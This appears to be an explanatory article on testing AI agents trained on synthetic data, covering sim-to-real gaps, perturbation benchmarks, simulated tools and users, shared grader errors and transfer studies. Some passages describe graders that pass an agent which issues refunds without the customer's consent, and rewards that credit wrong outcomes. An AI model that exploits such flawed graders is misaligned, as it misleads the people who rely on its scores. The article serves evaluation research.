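# Testing AI agents in real conditions before release when they were trained on synthetic data

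## What is an agent trained on synthetic data?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by acting through tools, software or a body. Examples include the software that drives a car and a program that reads a complaint, looks up the order, asks the customer a question and issues a refund. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Most current software agents run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text, and some of that text is commands that other programs carry out.

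Many developers now train agents partly or mainly on synthetic data, which is generated by software rather than recorded from real use. It ranges from a single made-up customer request to a working copy of a website. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, credits the scale, diversity and checkability of such data with essentially all the gains the company observed in the final phase of training. An agent trained this way may not meet a real customer until training has ended, so its developers have to test how it behaves in real conditions, preferably before release.

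### How an agent learns

An agent's environment is whatever it acts on and gets responses from, such as a website, a database, a customer or a road. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the standard formal description. The environment has a state, for example the contents of a shop's database and what the customer wants. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation, which usually reveals only part of that state. The agent may also receive a reward, a number that measures success. Its policy, written π(aₜ | hₜ), is the probability that it takes action aₜ given the history hₜ of everything it has observed and done so far. Training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward.

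A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes a system for producing training material, writes it as (s₀, t₁, o₁, s₁, …, tₙ, oₙ, sₙ), which lists the starting state and then, for each step, the tool the agent used, the observation it returned and the resulting state. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. That decision can depend on which part of the record the grader examines. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

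Agents learn from trajectories in two main ways. One is imitation, in which developers collect successful attempts by people or a stronger model, then train a new model until it tends to take the same next action in the same situation. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a family of browser agents this way at Microsoft in *Fara-1.5*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, and three automatic checkers examined whether each trajectory was correct, whether it was efficient, and whether the agent had consulted the user before an irreversible step. Only trajectories that passed all three checks were used for training. The imitated model's score is then an approximate upper limit on the new model's score.

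In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the actions in higher-scoring attempts more likely. One algorithm, group relative policy optimization, runs the same task several times and gives each attempt an advantage of (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If an agent tries the same refund eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Reinforcement learning therefore needs many tasks of suitable difficulty and an environment that returns to the same starting point for every attempt, which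 real websites and customers do not readily provide.

### What the synthetic material consists of

The simplest kind is the generated task, often with a generated demonstration of how to do it. For *Fara-1.5*, a language model received a summary of a website and proposed things that a busy professional or a student might want to do there. For Solar Open, a language model, simulators wrote whole conversations in which a user refines a request and an assistant calls tools; *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports 177,375 such samples. Other tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), on an earlier DeepSeek model, describes planning a three-day trip with no repeated hotel or restaurant and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a valid itinerary takes a long search, but a short program can check whether one follows the rules.

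The agent can act in coded copies of websites and apps. Awadallah and colleagues built six such clones by recording people using a real application and giving the recordings to a coding agent, which built a clone with its own pages, server and database. The first versions had dead buttons and missing edge cases, and fixing them usually took three to five rounds of human review. Other projects have favored breadth. *WebHarbor* (2026) offers 153 human-audited site environments, and *MintAct* (2026) offers about 16,300 tasks across 3,348 lightweight environments that coding agents generated. A clone need not match its original exactly. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a method that rebuilds sites from screenshots to preserve how they function, while allowing other differences.

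Some tools have no code behind them. When the agent calls an order-lookup tool, for example, a language model makes up a plausible reply. This is quick to set up, but the same lookup can return different prices on two attempts, which makes their rewards hard to compare. To keep replies consistent, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, stored every call and reply for a task and had the simulator check the list before answering. After training, the list held an average of about 30 entries per task. *AgentOmnia* favours coded environments as more stable than invented replies and easier to scale. By contrast, *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses one fairly small language model, with 8 billion parameters, to simulate both the tools and the user.

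A user simulator is a language model that plays the customer. It receives a goal, a personality and often some private facts. Lyu and colleagues removed details from the task and gave them only to the simulated user, so that the agent had to ask for them. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders simulated users by complexity, from cooperative users with a clear task to vague, emotional users and users with a lasting persona.

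Robotics and self-driving car researchers use physics and driving simulators. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes a simulator as a program that encodes a model of how a system behaves and then runs that model, leaving a trace that can serve as training data. Researchers have used the physics engine MuJoCo to train a policy for a robotic hand before moving it to the physical hand. Researchers have also used the driving simulator CARLA to produce labelled images of street objects that rarely appear in real footage, such as fire hydrants.

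### Why developers use it

The first reasons to train on synthetic data are cost and speed. Each practice attempt on the live web or a simulated phone ties up a page, an emulator or a virtual machine, whereas thousands of *MintAct*'s lightweight environments run on the training computers themselves. Commercial tools often charge per call, and *GTM* (2025) avoids that expense by using a model that imitates the tools' replies. Cloned websites also cost money, but the expense is one-time. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, puts the price at about $20,000 per site and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

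Live websites also keep changing. Microsoft built *Echoverse*, a set of twelve synthetic training worlds, because live pages get redesigned, dates move forward and hosts block automated traffic, while training needs a task to mean the same thing thousands of times. *CUA-Gym* (2026) gives similar reasons for building mock applications: real ones require logins, limit the number of requests, and have a state that can't be reset.

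Training on live sites can also cause harm, because a half-trained agent constantly makes mistakes that send messages, create accounts and place orders. Awadallah and colleagues did collect trajectories on live websites, but when the agent asked the simulated user for something that would lead to a real login, purchase or public post, a filter halted the attempt and discarded it. As a result, the agent never observes a completed purchase there. Synthetic copies of websites let it train on these missing steps. They also make it possible to train agents for email, banking, health records and company back offices, where much of the work that people want to automate requires a login.

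The last reason is that in a copy of a website, developers can base the reward on the database, which they own and can compare row by row before and after the attempt. On somebody else's website, a grader has to judge from screenshots and the agent's own report. In *Echoverse*, an agent that reports having closed a ticket fails unless the ticket's record changed. Checking the database still requires some judgement, since in *Fara-1.5* a language model decides whether the change is the one the task called for.

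### A matter of degree

Few agents learn from synthetic material alone, and a single task can mix synthetic and real parts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 85,267 agent tasks for reinforcement learning. In 4,417 of them, both the environment and the request were synthetic. In another 50,275, the agent used real web search to answer questions that a model had written. The rest paired real programming tools with problems taken from the internet. The synthetic share is therefore about 5% if both the environment and the request must be synthetic, or 64% if a synthetic request is enough.

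The phrase "trained on synthetic data" is unclear unless the reader knows whether the requests, the tools, the users, the demonstrations or the grading were synthetic. In the training mix of *Fara-1.5*, 12.8% of the data is trajectories from synthetic environments and 60% is trajectories from the web. The web trajectories used real websites, but one language model invented the tasks and another carried them out. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the opposite mixture. Its imitation tools reproduce the interfaces that employees and partner companies had used in their daily work, and failures from that work became new training tasks.

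### The refund agent

An invented example makes these parts concrete. An online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. Its design follows the retail part of *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The agent has three tools:

- order lookup, which returns the items, prices, delivery date and payment method of an order;
- refund, which sends money back to that payment method;
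- escalation, which hands the conversation to a member of staff.

The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, requires the customer's explicit agreement before any money moves, and leaves claims above $100 to a person.

The agent was trained entirely on synthetic data. A language model generated 5,000 customers, each with an order in a copy of the shop's database, a complaint, a writing style and a few facts the customer reveals only if asked. One customer bought two kettles at $40 each, found one cracked, and writes only that she wants her money back. In a good trajectory, the agent looks up the order, asks what is wrong, learns that only one kettle is cracked, offers $40, waits for her to agree, and issues the refund. The grader is a program that then checks the database and gives a reward of 1 if there is exactly one new refund, for $40, to the original card, and nothing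 else has changed. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

This grader passes an agent that breaks the policy by paying out without waiting for the customer's agreement, because the database still ends up in the correct state. *τ-bench* acknowledges the same weakness in its own grader. The refund example in Anthropic's guide checks both the final state and aspects of the conversation, such as whether the agent verified the customer's identity and explained the resolution clearly.

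The makers kept a further 500 invented customers out of training, and the finished agent handled 460 of them correctly, or 92%. At that point their knowledge stands roughly like this:

| | What the makers know | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The agent's success rate on invented customers it had not met before | How many real requests resemble the invented ones |
| Tools | The agent's calls work in the copied database | Whether the live order system returns the same fields, delays and errors |
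| Policy | The written rules | How experienced staff settle cases that the rules do not cover |
| Grading | The refund record was right in 460 cases | In how many of those cases the customer had agreed first |
| Rare cases | Results on the ones somebody thought to generate | What the others are, and how often they occur |

### Held-out tests, real cases and release

The 92% comes from a held-out synthetic test, meaning a test on artificial tasks that the developers kept out of training. How much such a test can reveal depends on what they held back. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) divides 500 generated websites into 350 for training, 75 for adjusting the method and 75 for the final test, and the test sites share no page templates or task constraints with the training sites. The refund agent's developers held back only customers, so their test used the same copied shop and the same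 language model to write the complaints. Both designs can expose an agent that has merely memorised its training tasks, but not an error that runs through the whole synthetic world, because the test contains the same error.

A test on real cases uses material from outside the simulation, such as messages that customers sent or the order system that a shop runs. The sim-to-real gap is the agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real environment. Tests can be real in some respects and artificial in others. Awadallah and colleagues evaluated their agents on live websites, including 300 tasks on 136 popular sites, but no user was present. Whenever an agent asked a question, the test software sent a fixed reply telling it to carry on. The results therefore provide almost no evidence of how the agents would handle real users, although they do show how the agents handled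 real web pages.

The refund agent is released on the day the shop opens it to all customers. Testing before release starts in the laboratory, where a mistake affects only the copied database. The agent then works through real conversations from the shop's records, followed by new requests for which it proposes actions that nobody carries out. Finally, it serves a small number of customers under supervision in a limited trial, where a wrong refund moves real money even though the agent is still unreleased.

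## How do synthetic worlds differ from real ones?

The refund agent handled 92% of its invented customers correctly. Suppose the shop later finds that it handles 78% of real customers correctly. Its sim-to-real gap is then 14 percentage points. The definition comes from robotics, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply it to agents built on large language models:

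G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

Here π is the agent's policy, and ψₛ and ψᵣ are its simulated and real scores.

The gap between simulated and real scores depends on the agent as well as the simulator, so another agent trained in the same simulated shop could have a larger or smaller gap. The two scores also have to measure the same thing. If a program checks the database in simulation but staff judge the real cases, some of the 14-point gap may only reflect stricter marking. Unusually easy real customers can also offset the effect of a badly copied order system, so a small gap doesn't prove that the simulator is accurate.

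Liu, Chen and colleagues look for the causes using the Markov decision process, the model of states, actions, observations and rewards from the previous section. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken, so the state must include everything relevant, such as whether a refund is already on its way. A simulation can differ from reality in four parts of this model: what the agent observes, which actions it has, how the environment responds, and what earns a reward. Testers can examine each part with a perturbation, a deliberate change to a test that leaves the agent's task the same.

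*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested all four parts in this way. It used 3,522 altered versions of 199 tasks that each require one correct tool call. The alterations covered 22 kinds of perturbation, based on documented software faults or published studies. The 21 models tested were mostly open models with up to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini. Both the clean and the altered tests are artificial, so the drops in performance measure how sensitive an agent is to a difference, not G.

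### What the agent observes

Simulated text is usually cleaner and less varied than what real users send. Real messages contain typing errors, irrelevant material and mistakes from speech recognition or scanned documents. The refund agent learned from complaints written by a language model, but a real customer might paste in a whole email thread or type the letter O for a zero in the order number. A suitable perturbation adds such errors to a complaint but leaves the correct refund unchanged.

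Typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for every model that Zhou and colleagues tested. Changing the language did far more damage in *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers translated the requests in an English tool-calling benchmark into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, and left the tools in English. Liu, Chen and colleagues give these error rates from that work:

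| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

In most of the additional errors in Chinese, the agent had understood the request. Suppose the shop's refund tool accepts only a few English codes, such as "damaged", in its reason field. A customer writes in Chinese that her kettle arrived damaged. The agent finds the right order, chooses the right tool and enters the right amount, but copies the Chinese word for "damaged" into the reason field. The software rejects the call because that word isn't on its list of codes.

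To check this explanation, Luo and colleagues translated the requests again but left the words that belonged in the tool's fields in English. Several models, including GPT-5, then made fewer errors, and some did at least as well as they had in English. With Igbo, for which models have little training text, the models seldom copied Igbo words into the fields, so a larger share of their errors came from misunderstanding the request. The researchers also tried telling the models to write the values in English, translating the request beforehand, and translating the values afterwards. These measures helped with Chinese and Hindi but did not raise performance to the English level, partly because a translation can replace the expected word with a synonym.

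The scoring counts any such synonym as an error. That is realistic for a field with fixed codes but too strict for one that accepts free text, so the table may overstate how often real software would reject the calls. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) therefore scores the language of the values separately from their correctness. Newer models may also make this mistake less often. In *BabelArena* (2026), which covers GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 among others, explicitly language-related errors account for only 3–5% of failures. Agents still score lower outside English in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), so fixing the tool calls would not close the whole language gap. If a shop simulates only English-speaking customers, its 92% will not reflect that gap.

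### Which actions it has

A training environment tends to offer a short list of clearly different tools. A company's real list grows over the years and contains old versions, near-duplicates and tools that two departments gave similar names. The refund agent practised with three tools, but the live shop might also have one that issues store credit, one that cancels an order, and a refund tool left over from an earlier payment system.

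Testers can imitate real conditions by adding a tool with the same name as the correct one but a missing or wrong description, or a tool that does something similar to the correct one. Most models in *AgentRobustBench* lost 10 to 20 points, mainly because of the tools with identical names. A few of the largest models lost little or nothing.

Tool descriptions can also vary in language. In *SEATauBench* (2026), agents completed an average of 68% of tasks when all the tool descriptions were in English, and 55% when they were in a mixture of five languages. Most of the drop came with the second language, and adding more made little difference.

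### How the environment responds

In a typical simulation, a tool call succeeds at once. Real services time out, limit the number of requests, return incomplete data and change their fields without notice. Zhou and colleagues reproduced such failures by intercepting the agent's first call, returning an error message and scoring what the agent did next. Accuracy fell by about 30 points on average. One small model failed 808 of these cases. It made a wrong call in 53% of them and no further call in the other 47%, where it typically told the user to try again later.

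The first call failed in every one of these tests, so the 30-point loss has to be weighted by how often calls fail in practice. If the shop's order system fails on one request in 50, a 30-point loss on those requests lowers the overall score by about 0.6 points. Only records from the real system can show how often it fails.

The scoring also gives full credit for repeating the correct call, which is sensible for an order lookup but risky for a refund. A payment system can send the money and then time out before confirming, so a second call would pay the customer twice. The agent should look up the order before trying again, but if it trained in a simulator where timed-out calls never take effect, it would learn to retry without checking.

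Services can also return altered or corrupted replies that look normal. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, ran seven models on 15,456 perturbed cases and found that changes to what the tools returned did the most damage. They class these changes as observation perturbations because the agent reads a tool's reply. Zhou and colleagues used that label only for changes to requests and tool descriptions, so the two benchmarks' findings on how much observation matters do not conflict.

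### When a language model plays the environment

When a language model invents the tools' replies, the environment's accuracy depends on how well the model can track what each action changes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability with 400 single tool calls from 167 coded environments. For each call, the model received the environment's complete state, the agent's action and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. The researchers then compared its predictions with the results of running the real code, so no language model took part in the grading.

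They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly in 99–100% of cases. When it changed something, they were right in only 10–23%. Switching on the models' reasoning modes left the figure at 19–25%. A larger set of 1,300 calls, with 100 for each number of changes from 0 to 12, shows how the scores vary. The ranges run from the worst model to the best:

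| Changes to stored data | Reply correct | Resulting state correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57–69% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 27–95% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 33–93% | 22–39% |
| 5 | 27–87% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 11–89% | 6–24% |
| 12 | 23–56% | 0–10% |

Difficulty depends on the kind of changes a call makes as well as their number. In the original 400 cases, the calls with many changes that models got right were repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Calls that updated several unrelated fields were much harder.

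Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because one wrong field out of five fails the whole case. Between 23% and 28% of the failures with three or more changes also involved values such as the server's clock time, which nobody could predict from the code. But the test was easier in one way than simulating a shop during training, when a model may have to work out the current state from the conversation so far, often without any code to read.

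A more serious problem for training is that a reply can be correct when the state behind it is wrong. In the original set, the model GLM-5 gave the right reply to 90% of the calls with five changes but the right state for only 2%. If such a model simulated the refund tool, it might reply that the refund had gone through but leave the order marked as unpaid. The agent could then look up the order, see no refund and issue another, or it could stop correctly and receive a reward of 0 because the grader found no refund in the records. Storing earlier replies, as Lyu and colleagues did, keeps a simulator consistent but does not correct a reply that was wrong the first time.

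Specialised training helped a little. *EnvSimBench* trained a model with only 4 billion parameters for this task, and it predicted 45.3% of all states correctly, against 42.3% for the best of the seven general models. Its accuracy was also close to zero on most calls with five or more changes. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer a coded environment for tools that change several records at once, although the code can also contain mistakes.

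### What earns a reward

Developers reward what they can check easily, which may leave out things that matter to the people who will use the agent. Among these, Liu, Chen and colleagues emphasise time and money. The refund agent earns a reward of 1 for the correct refund whether it looks up the order once or twenty times, and whether the customer waits ten seconds or ten minutes. The grader also doesn't check for the customer's agreement.

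One perturbation tests whether the agent chooses the cheaper of two tools that do the same job. Zhou and colleagues gave the more expensive tool a name ending in "Fast" or "Budget", although its description listed the higher cost. This produced the largest drop of the four parts, about 40 points on average, because models chose by name. The result shows that agents can overlook information about cost, but the scoring rule stayed the same throughout, so the test can't be used to find something the reward leaves out, such as the customer's consent. To find such an omission, the shop would have to ask experienced staff to judge a sample of conversations and compare their verdicts with the grader's.

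### Rare cases go missing

A simulator can represent each case well and still contain the wrong mixture of cases. A language model asked to write a customer complaint will tend to write a typical one, so a customer who paid half the price with a gift card that has since expired may never appear.

The evidence that synthetic data leaves out rare situations is indirect. When Zhou and colleagues needed messages with realistic typing errors, they found that stronger models tended to correct the errors silently or refuse to add them, so they used the older GPT-4o-mini. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which code from a language model varied less than the code in its training data, and changing the model's sampling settings did not solve the problem. Neither result measures how many rare situations are missing from agents' training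 data.

A developer might not notice the omission. Suppose the expired gift card comes up in one of every 1,000 real conversations, but the generator produces it only a tenth as often. There is then a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 training customers has one, and a 95% chance that none of the 500 test customers does. The agent could fail every such case and still score 92%. There is also no established check that would catch the omission. According to Li and colleagues, researchers have good methods for testing whether a generated environment is correct, but have done much less work on measuring its diversity or its fidelity to the real world.

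### Errors that the models share

Developers often use the same language model, or closely related ones, to write the tasks, play the users and grade the results. An error shared across these roles produces no disagreement that would reveal it. Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but the model writes the tasks as if the 30 days began at purchase. It marks a valid claim as one to refuse, the simulated customer accepts the refusal, and the agent earns a full reward for refusing. Checking the database with a program would not catch the error, because the same model supplied the expected answer.

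Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, although random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models also overrated the weaker models they graded, because they marked shared errors as correct.

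The same thing happened when models simulated environments. In one *EnvSimBench* case, an agent recorded three wildlife sightings with valid coordinates. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 all treated latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid and rejected the sightings, although the tool's code accepted them. A developer comparing the three simulators would have taken their agreement as confirmation that the coordinates were invalid.

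Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, both will accept it about 2.5% of the time, so five times as many errors go undetected.

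Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the false claims that both models accepted in tests of 15 open models. The researchers used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The tests used fixed true-or-false statements, so the percentages do not carry over directly to agents, but they suggest that a second model is a weak safeguard unless it is also more accurate.

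A different kind of automatic grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of grading system. The cause could be shared training, ambiguous grading instructions or disagreement among the human raters. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each grader's errors against known correct answers, separately for each model it grades. For the refund agent, the shop's staff would have to supply those answers.

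### What randomising the simulator can fix

Robotics researchers' standard response to an inaccurate simulator is domain randomisation. They vary values such as the friction of a floor or the weight of an object widely during training, rather than trying to find the exact values, so that the real world resembles one more variation. This can prepare an agent for any real condition within those ranges. But if the simulator has no setting for some way in which it differs from the real world, that difference remains in every version, however widely the designers vary everything else.

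Zhou and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter model's clean training tasks with versions that had altered requests, tool lists and tool descriptions, but no runtime errors such as timeouts. The performance drop from misleading cost information shrank from 45 points to 33. The drop from confusing tool lists did not shrink, although the training included them. The drop from runtime errors shrank by about 27%, from 31.5 points to 23.1, even though the model had no practice on such errors. The researchers attribute this to the newly trained model giving up less often after a failed call.

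A further experiment measured how much the choice of variations matters. After training on clean data, the model correctly handled 18.8% of cases with misleading cost information. Training on the other kinds of variation raised this to 23.0%, and including the misleading cases in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. Variations not aimed at this problem therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement.

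This kind of spillover works only if the unforeseen problem calls for the same habit as the problems in training. Persistence helps when a lookup times out, but when a refund times out after the money has moved, trying again could pay the customer twice. The refund agent's developers could vary the delays, error messages and tool names across 10,000 copies of the shop, but if a timeout in every copy means that no money moved, the agent will still learn that trying again is safe. Roboticists also use grounding methods, which correct a simulator by comparing its responses with those of the real system. The developers could discover the double payment this way if they had records of what the real payment system does after a timeout.

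## Does skill learned in synthetic worlds carry over to real tasks?

An agent can learn something useful from an inaccurate simulator. Suppose the refund agent handled 60% of real customers correctly before its synthetic training and 78% afterwards. The training improved its performance on real customers by 18 percentage points. Researchers call this improvement transfer, and they measure it by testing the agent on real tasks before and after the training. Transfer is separate from the sim-to-real gap, which is 14 points here because the trained agent scores 92% on invented customers. To find out whether synthetic material is as good as real material, researchers also have to train the same model on real material and compare the results.

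Few experiments include all of these tests. What counts as real also varies by experiment, and can be a live app, a question about real facts or, in some cases, another simulation.

### Copies of phone apps

*GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Its agents operate mini-apps, which run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat and offer services such as shopping and food delivery. The researchers built a separate copy of the app for each task. First, an existing agent attempted the task in the real app, producing a record of screenshots and actions. Even failed attempts were usable, because they showed what the pages looked like and how they connected. A code-writing model then used the record to list the files needed for a small web application and wrote them one at a time. Each copy contains only what its task requires, plus a few plausible wrong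 choices so that the agent can't succeed by picking the only item on offer.

The same model writes the reward into the copy's code. For the task of ordering a beef burger without onions, the paper gives a formula that amounts to this:

r = α · [the basket contains the burger] + (1 − α) · [the basket contains no onion]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. With α = 0.5, the right burger with onions earns 0.5. The program reads the basket from the app's stored data, but the reward still depends on how well the code-writing model wrote the conditions. As written, the formula also gives 0.5 for an empty basket, because it contains no onions. The model is instructed not to give a reward for merely opening the app, which would catch this particular error.

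The model then reviewed its own code and wrote a script that tried to complete the task in the copy. If the check failed, the model started again, up to five times in all. About 83% of the 1,118 copies passed. Cao and colleagues kept the last version of the 194 that failed, so that the agents trained in copies would practise the same tasks as the agent trained in real apps. The whole set cost $302 to generate.

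The experiment used 969 tasks for training and 149 others for testing. Every agent started from the same 32-billion-parameter model, already trained to imitate recorded actions. After reinforcement learning, the agents attempted the 149 test tasks in the real apps, and people judged the results. The starting model completed 55 tasks (36.91%), the agent trained in the real apps completed 61 (40.94%), and the agent trained in copies of the apps with coded rewards completed 63 (42.28%).

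The paper reports a 3.27% relative gain over real-app training, which is a difference of two tasks. A difference this small could easily be chance, and the paper gives a single score for each training method, with no margin of error. The two agents also learned from different graders. WeChat's stored data couldn't be accessed, so in the real apps a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, judged success from the screen. An agent trained in the copies with this kind of grader completed 62 tasks.

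The fairest reading is a tie, which is a good result for the copies because practice in them is faster and cheaper. An action took 4.81 seconds in a real app and 0.42 seconds in a copy. The researchers estimate that 12,000 practice attempts in the real apps would cost more than $28,000, mostly for rented phones, while the copies run on the developers' own computers. However, the result comes from a single platform, and other researchers can't repeat the test because the tasks are proprietary.

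### What the copies' own scores would have suggested

Cao and colleagues also made copies of the 149 test tasks, so each agent has a simulated and a real score on matching tasks. Both the coded grader and the vision-language model marked the simulated attempts. The gaps below are in percentage points:

| Training | Real apps | Copies, coded grader | Gap | Copies, model grader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
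| Starting model | 36.91% | 38.93% | 2.0 | 63.76% | 26.8 |
| Real apps, model's rewards | 40.94% | 44.30% | 3.4 | 63.76% | 22.8 |
| Copies, model's rewards | 41.61% | 47.65% | 6.0 | 69.80% | 28.2 |
| Copies, coded rewards | 42.28% | 48.99% | 6.7 | 71.81% | 29.5 |

For the best agent, G is 29.5 points with the model grader and 6.7 with the coded grader. The model grader counted 107 successes in the copies, the coded grader counted 73, and people counted 63 in the real apps. The choice of grader therefore accounts for 34 of the 44 tasks in the larger gap. In one ride-booking task, the agent chose the wrong stops along the way, which the coded grader caught and the model grader missed. Even the smaller gap compares scores from two different graders, since people graded the real attempts.

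With the coded grader, the gap was larger for the agents trained in copies. It was 3 tasks for the starting model, 5 for the agent trained in real apps and 10 for the best agent. One likely reason is that the same method produced the training copies and the test copies. An agent could learn habits that work in those copies but not in a real app, such as expecting buttons in certain places.

These counts are small, but they show how a developer could be misled. In the copies, the best agent solved 15 more tasks than the starting model. In the real apps it solved 8 more, so the simulated scores made the benefit of training look almost twice as large as it was. The model grader also understated a benefit. Its scores showed no gain from training in the real apps, although people counted six more successes. The coded grader ranked the four agents in the same order as people did, which suggests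 that it could help a developer choose between versions, but this is weak evidence because some of the agents were only one real task apart.

### Replicas of four websites

Awadallah and colleagues tested transfer to live websites. They used their cloning method to build replicas of the recipe site Allrecipes, Apple's website, and two sites where developers share their work, Hugging Face and GitHub. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on successful attempts in the replicas and tested it on the live sites. The control was the same model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, which taught it to work with the test software. The last column gives the scores of the finished *Fara-1.5* model of the same size, which trained on the full data mix:

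| Live site | Control | With replica training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% | 89.8% |

The score rose on all four sites, although the live versions had advertisements, delays and layouts that the replicas lacked. This is good evidence that practice in a replica can help on the real site.

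Awadallah and colleagues also conclude that the replicas are reasonably faithful, but the control can't establish that. The model that also trained on replicas had seen more data than the control, and all the extra data concerned the four sites in the test. It may have improved because it learned what people do on GitHub or how a recipe search usually works, which it might have learned equally well from a crude copy. The researchers could test this by training another model on the same number of attempts in deliberately crude copies of the same sites. If that model also reached about 83%, the realism of the replicas would not explain the gain. Training a model on the same number of attempts on the live sites would show how much worse the replicas are for training. The finished model doesn't provide that comparison because it trained on far more data of every kind.

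The paper gives no scores inside the four replicas, so the gap between simulated and real performance is unknown. In the six synthetic apps in the main training mix, which include email and a calendar, the finished 9-billion-parameter model completed 71.8% of new tasks. This is not far below the 79.4% completed by the GPT-5.4 agent it had learned to imitate. There is no matching test on real email accounts or calendars.

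The same six apps also test transfer in the opposite direction. Fara-7B, an earlier model trained only on the open web, completed 73.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, which uses live websites, but only 18.8% of those in the synthetic apps. Practice on real pages did not prepare it for unfamiliar software, but part of the drop may have occurred because its training taught it never to take an irreversible step. Some tasks in these apps consist of such a step, like sending an email, so the model would fail them by behaving as its developers intended.

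### Fictional worlds and real facts

In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained agents in worlds that share no facts with the real one, unlike replicas, which resemble the place where the agent will work. The agents answer questions by searching a collection of documents. A rule-based program, which uses no language model, generates 1,000 fictional people with relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies, and fills in a template article about each. The questions follow chains of up to seven relationships, such as the hobby of a friend of somebody's sister. A logic program computes the answers from the same data, which avoids the risk that a task writer and a grader share an error.

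The researchers trained four small models, with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, on about 55,000 such questions. They then tested the models on six sets of multi-step questions, five of them about real facts. Every model improved on every set, as measured by F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the expected one. Qwen2.5-7B's score, for example, rose from 29.1 to 66.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set based on Wikipedia.

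Kabra and colleagues also trained the same models on 55,000 real questions about Wikipedia articles from 2018. These are the results for the two Qwen models, from one training run:

| Test | 3B: untrained | 3B: fictional | 3B: real | 7B: untrained | 7B: fictional | 7B: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 | 61.5 | 65.9 | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 | 56.0 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
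| MuSiQue | 21.9 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
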